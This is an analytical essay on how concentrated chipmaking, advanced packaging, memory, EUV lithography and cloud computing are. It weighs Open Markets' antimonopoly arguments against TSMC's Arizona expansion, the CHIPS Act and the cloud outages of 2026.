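TSMC and UMC both grew out of the same Taiwanese state research institute, built fabs in the same city and faced the same trade rules, yet TSMC's revenue in 2020 was 7.4 times UMC's. Government support can help to explain why Taiwan has foundries, but not why TSMC grew so much larger than UMC.

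Scale better explains why a few companies control leading-edge chipmaking than why so much of the capacity is in Taiwan. A company may need to be very large to afford leading-edge fabs, but it does not have to put nearly all of them on one island. Lower costs and nearby engineers and suppliers favoured Taiwan, and no government required TSMC or its customers to weigh those savings against the risk. Lynn's argument is strongest on this point, and a subsidy or sourcing rule could spread out the fabs without making TSMC smaller.

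### The CHIPS Act as an antimonopoly law

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $52 billion for the industry, with $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $13 billion for research and development, according to The American Prospect (2025). The manufacturing money is a one-time sum, and TSMC alone may invest well over that amount in 2026.

Open Markets was lukewarm about the proposed subsidy at first. In May 2022, Julien called it a "corporate giveaway" with "no strings attached" in the institute's newsletter, *The Corner*. By August the bill had some conditions, and in *Two Cheers for the New CHIPS and Science Act* Julien judged it a benefit on balance, though it did not curb the offshoring and single sourcing that had caused the problem. Lynn went much further in 2024, telling the Senate that the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy, were "two of the most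 important antimonopoly actions" in the history of Congress.

The description makes sense if a place can be a monopoly, as a company can. Lynn uses "antimonopoly" for any policy that breaks a chokepoint, and a fab in Arizona reduces the world's dependence on Hsinchu. But if TSMC owns that fab, control stays with the same company.

The American Economic Liberties Project, a separate antimonopoly group, made this objection when the government announced a $6.6 billion grant to TSMC. In the group's *$6.6 Billion in Subsidies to TSMC Won't Fix Deep Market Structure Issues* (2024), Todd Achilles of the University of California, Berkeley, said TSMC had more than 60 per cent of the world's foundry revenue and more than 80 per cent of the profits. He accused TSMC and Apple of blocking new entrants and estimated that loan guarantees and tax credits would bring the public contribution to over $20 billion.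 The group wants the money to support newcomers until four independent leading-edge foundries operate in the United States.

High profits do not prove that TSMC excludes competitors, since a company with the best process would also earn them. The objection about control is still sound, and Open Markets has made it too. Announcing the institute's *Identifying Bottlenecks in the Supply Chains of Key Sectors*, Julien said that redistributing capacity was not enough and that governments "must break up monopolistic control". The difficulty with four foundries is cost, because they would have to divide the orders that now pay for TSMC's fabs, and each would need to master processes that Intel has struggled with for years.

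The law's conditions mostly concern China. Recipients may have to return money if they expand chipmaking in a "country of concern" or share sensitive technology with certain foreign entities, according to CSIS's *Sourcing Requirements and U.S. Technological Competitiveness*. Julien had wanted the law to forbid buybacks as well. The Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* reports that GlobalFoundries, which won up to $1.5 billion, later announced $500 million in buybacks.

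Intel, the only American candidate for a second leading-edge source, announced in March 2024 that it would receive up to $8.5 billion. A few months later it cut investment and began mass layoffs, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports industrial policy. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, largely by converting unpaid grants into equity. Julien had suggested public equity as a condition of subsidies in 2021. The stake came without a board seat, so taxpayers will share in any recovery but have little say over how Intel spends its money.

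### What TSMC has built in Arizona

Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC's first American fab of this generation now makes 4-nanometre chips in volume and contributes to the company's profits. The other plants are at earlier stages. The dates below come from Chen, EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) and the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

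| Plant | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024 |
| Second fab | Equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026; 3-nanometre output due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth phase | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 |
| First advanced packaging plant | Ground broken by April 2026; opening planned by 2029 |

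The date for advanced packaging matters as much as the fabs, because the leading AI chips cannot work without this step, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. TSMC's existing advanced packaging plants are in Taiwan, so for the next few years a blockade could hold up even processors made in Phoenix.

TSMC's US plans are far larger than its present output there. The company has committed $265 billion to 12 US fabs and packaging plants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced a further $100 billion at the December groundbreaking, which would bring the total to $365 billion. But the company confirmed that the total was still $265 billion,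 according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026), so the lower figure is safer to use.

Sources disagree on how much of this is due to the CHIPS Act. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Last Gasps of Bidenomics* points out that TSMC announced its Arizona project before Congress had introduced the law. That first plan was for $12 billion. In an article carried by the speakers' agency WWSG, Mike Schmidt, who helped negotiate the $6.6 billion award, credits it with securing a $65 billion commitment to three fabs and TSMC's most advanced processes. Even if he is right, the award directly accounts for no more than a quarter of today's commitment.

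The Commerce Department attributes the latest $100 billion to the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. In July, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, attributed it to the company's expectation that strong demand for AI chips will last for years (Yang, 2026, *TSMC sees structural AI growth, expands Arizona capex*). These explanations can both be true, because strong demand explains why TSMC wants more fabs somewhere, and tariffs and subsidies help explain why it chose Arizona. If demand weakens, the unbuilt fabs will be the easiest to cancel.

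### Does spreading production pay for itself?

Lynn promised in 2012 that reorganising production "will pay for itself", because almost any step that made the system more resilient would also make it more competitive and open to new ideas. He did not estimate the cost. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, says that a US fab has historically cost 30 to 50 per cent more to build and run than one in Asia, and that tax breaks and other incentives have narrowed the gap. The association lobbies for those incentives, so it has a reason to stress the difference.

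If that range applied to the whole $265 billion, TSMC would be paying roughly $60 billion to $90 billion more than for the same plants in Asia. If losing Taiwan's fabs would cost the United States 5 per cent of a year's output, or about $1.5 trillion, and the Arizona plants could prevent all of that loss, they would justify their extra cost if the chance of it happening during their lifetime were 4 to 6 per cent. They would prevent only part of the loss, so the chance would have to be higher, but many governments would still consider the extra cost a low price for the protection.

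This argument differs from Lynn's because insurance is worth buying even if it never makes production cheaper. Lynn expected savings from greater competition, but more TSMC fabs add no competitor. The first Arizona fab's profits show that production outside Taiwan can be viable, but the plant has had public support and opened during a boom in demand for AI chips, which could have offset higher costs.

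The economist Anne Krueger (2022) agreed that it makes sense to diversify sources of chips but doubted that large subsidies would keep American chipmakers on top. Diversifying doesn't require American chipmakers to lead, since a foreign company's fab in Arizona, Germany or Japan also protects buyers from an earthquake in Taiwan. But a single company has little reason to pay for that protection alone. The CHIPS Act puts much of the cost on taxpayers, while Open Markets' sourcing rule would put it on importers and, eventually, their customers.

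## How does the argument apply to the computing power behind AI?

In *Built to Break*, Lynn extended his argument to computing with the example of the 2002 crisis between India and Pakistan, which Friedman counts as a success for supply chains. By then, offices in India were doing data entry, cheque processing and programming for General Electric, American Express and other multinationals, and sending the results abroad in real time. Lynn argued that the electromagnetic pulse from a single nuclear explosion would have shut down India's telecoms and left those companies unable to process even basic information.

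After the attacks of 11 September, the Federal Reserve told large firms to store key financial data in at least two distant places, so the records were fairly safe. The danger lay in the concentrated capacity to process them, which backup copies could not replace. The same distinction applies to AI. A company that keeps copies of a trained model on several continents still needs chips, electricity and a data centre to run any of them.

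In his 2024 Senate testimony, Lynn asked Congress to target concentrations in cloud computing, the storage and processing power that companies rent from large data centres over the internet. He said the rapid development of AI made this more urgent. Lynn classed cloud computing as a domestic concentration, alongside aircraft manufacturing, so the main danger for the United States would be a breakdown rather than a foreign embargo. He cited a study by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington research organisation, which said that governments' core interest in the cloud was to reduce the risk of a "systemic failure". He did not mention that the study also found significant security gains in handing infrastructure to large, experienced providers.

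### What does Open Markets propose?

The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, published in May 2025, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity. It proposes regulating the cloud as a utility, like electricity. A dedicated regulator would audit providers, run stress tests and make it easier to move data between providers. The three companies would have to sell their cloud businesses. Governments would buy more from other providers and fund some "public compute" for sensitive data, researchers and start-ups.

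Audits, stress tests and a wider choice of suppliers address fragility. The forced sale and rules against the opaque pricing and obstacles to switching that The Nation (2025) highlighted in the report address market power. Easier data transfer would help with both. The sale alone would do little for fragility, because Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, could still run the same software in the same data centres for the same customers after becoming independent.

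The Open Markets Institute's leading example of fragility is the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and caused damage that the institute put at over $5 billion. CrowdStrike is not one of the three big cloud providers, so breaking them up would not have stopped its update.

The Open Markets Institute's *Taming the Hyperscalers*, a February 2026 brief on Europe, concentrates on market power. It proposes bringing Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the EU's rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms with special legal duties, and requiring fair terms for all customers. It also proposes moving towards separating the cloud businesses from their owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 72 per cent of the European cloud market, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU needs to do to challenge Big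 Tech cloud dominance*.

The institute also makes a security argument in Europe. In *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act*, its European director, Max von Thun, asked why Europe should depend on three foreign companies for the cloud when it would not accept that for its power grid. This is Lynn's warning about coercion, but with the United States now as the country that could cut off supply.

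The argument about Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, concerns only market power. FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, put Nvidia's market share at about 85 per cent and its gross margin at 73.4 per cent. Its Blackwell chip sells for up to $40,000 and costs an estimated $6,400 to produce, excluding research. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have designed alternatives, but Google rents out its chips through its own cloud rather than selling them. Developers must tailor AI software to a particular chip, so a customer who builds on Google's cannot easily leave. FitzGerald wants rules that make switching easier and doubts that rivals will get the chips while the same companies own both the chip designs and the clouds.

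More competition for Nvidia would not make the supply of chips much safer, because TSMC also manufactures Google's and Amazon's alternatives. A blockade of Taiwan could cut off all three companies' chips.

The institute sometimes presents a complaint that is mainly about dominance as one about fragility. When Nvidia wanted to buy Run:ai, whose software shares out work among AI chips, *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia's Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* warned that Nvidia's hold on a critical input endangered Europe's "resilience". But the purchase would not have moved or closed any chip plants. The Commission approved it without conditions, a decision the institute regretted in *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*.

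A newer argument concerns buyers. In February, the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) argued that a handful of rich technology firms could now disrupt the whole electronics industry by buying up memory chips. It cited forecasts by the research firm IDC that PC sales would fall by up to 9 per cent in 2026 and smartphone sales by up to 5 per cent. By December, IDC expected both to fall by about 14 per cent, according to Android Authority. The disruption is real, but it does not prove that concentration among buyers was to blame, because a surge of orders from many smaller buyers could have caused the same shortage.

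Vanderbilt Law School's *Solutions for lack of competition and security risks in the cloud computing* describes a report that separates the competition argument from the security argument. The report lists five market failures, including high switching costs, and two security risks, including the dependence of many sectors on the same three providers. Separating the arguments makes it easier to check whether a remedy fits the problem.

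### Testing the AI chip supply chain

The table applies Lynn's three conditions (a concentrated keystone part, a disaster that cuts it off and no ready substitute) to four links in the production of AI chips. The verdicts are not Lynn's. The figures for TSMC and ASML come from Kumar's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026).

| Link | Main suppliers | Location | Time to replace | Fit with Lynn's test |
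|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC makes over 90 per cent of advanced chips | Mostly Taiwan | Two to five years, by RAND's 2023 estimate | Strong |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC leads; Intel and Samsung have their own methods | TSMC's plants are in Taiwan | About three years, judging by TSMC's schedule in Arizona | Strong |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Mostly South Korea | Years for a new plant | Partial |
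| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML alone | Netherlands | No rival to turn to; ASML needed about two decades to develop it | Strong, but with a delayed effect |

Fabrication fits the test best because the possible substitutes are weak. *Chip competition is getting fierce* (Liao, 2026) compares three of them. Intel still has to prove it can deliver enough working chips on time, Samsung has the same difficulty with processors, and Japan's state-backed Rapidus has no record of large-scale production. Liao adds that TSMC intends to keep Taiwan as its main centre for mass production and use its foreign fabs for local customers and as a safeguard.

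Packaging adds a second dependence on Taiwan. Liao writes that memory speed, heat and package size increasingly limit AI chips, so packaging matters more with each generation. Intel and Samsung could take some of the work, but a chip designed around TSMC's packaging cannot simply move to another company's.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. Three companies supply it, so the argument applies only partly, because losing one would leave two. But having three suppliers helps less when none has spare capacity. In December, Android Authority reported an IDC estimate that AI orders and long-term supply agreements already take about half of all memory capacity. Much of the production is also in South Korea, the country whose share of ordinary memory chips worried Lynn in 2012, so a war there could disrupt two suppliers at once.

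ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. No other link in the supply chain has so few suppliers. A fire at ASML would not cause a crash within days, because the machines it has already delivered would keep working, but fabs would struggle to expand and would run short of spare parts over time. Kumar also recounts a 2024 report that ASML can switch its machines off remotely, in case China seizes TSMC's fabs. If the report is correct, one Dutch company has some control over production in every country that uses the machines.

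Some lesser-known equipment could pass the test too. Lin shows in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using data from about 2021, that two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96 per cent of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material. Japan also made 88 per cent of wafer handlers, but that share matters much less because the machines are simpler and producers in five other countries could step in.

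Existing AI services would continue even if AI chip production stopped completely, because they run on chips that are already in data centres and can work for years. This differs from Lynn's example of car factories, where Toyota could not finish a car without its piston rings. Server makers would stop first, followed by companies building new data centres. AI providers could not meet rising demand or easily train much larger models.

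### When do many data centres fail as one?

Cloud services do not meet Lynn's first condition as he wrote it, because each large provider has data centres in many countries. Having many sites helps when the damage is physical. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that drone strikes hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and that customers moved their work to other Amazon sites. In October, a cable fault cut the main power to one of Google's three London zones. The failure disrupted banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours but did not spread beyond the London region.

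A different kind of outage hit Microsoft on the afternoon of 12 November 2026, Greenwich time. It affected email, Teams meetings and other services in 74 countries and lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. As Constantin explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026), a July update had introduced a defect into the gateway servers that direct traffic to these services. Under heavy load, the defect used up a server's processing capacity and memory. Microsoft had missed it because its load tests focused on less powerful machines, where the problem was milder.

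Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three ordinary events that together triggered the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its daily peak. When a server failed, the system automatically sent its traffic to healthy ones, which then failed for the same reason. Within two hours more than 80 per cent were unresponsive. Microsoft had divided its network into geographical sections to contain failures, but the divisions did not stop the spread, as Komaitis (2026) points out in *The Internet Is Decentralised. The Infrastructure We Depend On Is Not*.

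Organisations that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers kept their service, as Deutscher reported in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (2026). They depended on the same company but not on the same gateways. Concentrated control thus becomes a single point of failure when many sites share software or a control system that can spread a fault between them, but not necessarily when the sites can work independently and have spare capacity for each other's traffic. For cloud services, Lynn's first condition should therefore cover what the sites share as well as where they are.

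The effects in Britain were serious but brief. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reports that almost all National Health Service trusts lost email and that hospitals cancelled some operations, including caesareans. The minister responsible told Parliament that emergency departments had stayed open and that a longer outage could have been worse. Cloud failures are more frequent than the loss of a fab but milder, because Microsoft could repair its code in a day, while a destroyed fab would take years to replace.

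The outage mainly hit office software, not the chips that run AI models, although it disabled features of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that draw on users' mailboxes. A similar failure could be harder on AI users because of the lock-in FitzGerald describes. A company that has written its software for Google's chips cannot quickly move to Amazon's cloud when Google's goes down. FitzGerald objects to lock-in because it raises prices and protects incumbents, but it also meets Lynn's third condition, the lack of a ready substitute. Rules that make switching easier would address both problems.

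### Is scale worth the risk?

Large providers reply that their size makes them secure and reliable. After an outage in October 2025, Amazon defended its record by saying that customers choose it for secure and scalable services, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency*. The computer scientist Benjamin Lee told CyberScoop, in *With each cloud outage calls for government action grow louder*, that shared data centres are much more efficient than smaller private ones but have also created, to some extent, a single point of failure.

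Stratechery's *Resiliency and Scale* notes that data centres used to fail all the time, but each failure might affect only one customer. Cheap, easy hosting then drew so many companies to the same place that a failure at one site in Northern Virginia can now disrupt nearly everyone.

Suppose 100 hospitals run their own servers and each loses a day a year, on different dates. If they all move to one provider that fails for a day every two years, the average hospital has half as much downtime. But all 100 now fail together, and none can send patients to a neighbour whose systems still work. A provider's reliability record reflects the reduced downtime but not the added harm from simultaneous failures.

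Companies can protect themselves in two ways. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends using several regions of one provider, which it says gives high availability at a reasonable extra cost. That would have protected a company from the drone strikes in the Gulf but not from Microsoft's shared defect. Using several providers protects against both. The Atlanta construction firm McKenney's did this and was unharmed by the 2025 Amazon outage, according to McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025), which adds that most businesses cannot afford it. Using several providers makes most sense for hospitals, police forces and other essential services, whose failures harm people who had no say in the choice of provider.

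Open Markets answers the argument from scale with utility regulation. Its 2025 report does not call for the state to replace private companies as the main provider. Regulating a network as a utility is a common way to keep the savings of a very large system while limiting its owner's power. This is reasonable for ordinary cloud services, provided the regulator can test for shared defects like Microsoft's.

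The argument is less complete for frontier AI, the most capable models, because the money for the largest projects comes from the companies that Open Markets wants to break up. FitzGerald puts the cost of Amazon's Project Rainier, a cluster of its own AI chips in Indiana, at $11 billion. Google first used its AI chips in 2015, long before they could challenge Nvidia. A separate cloud company could still raise money for such projects from investors and AI developers, but it could no longer use profits from online shopping or search.
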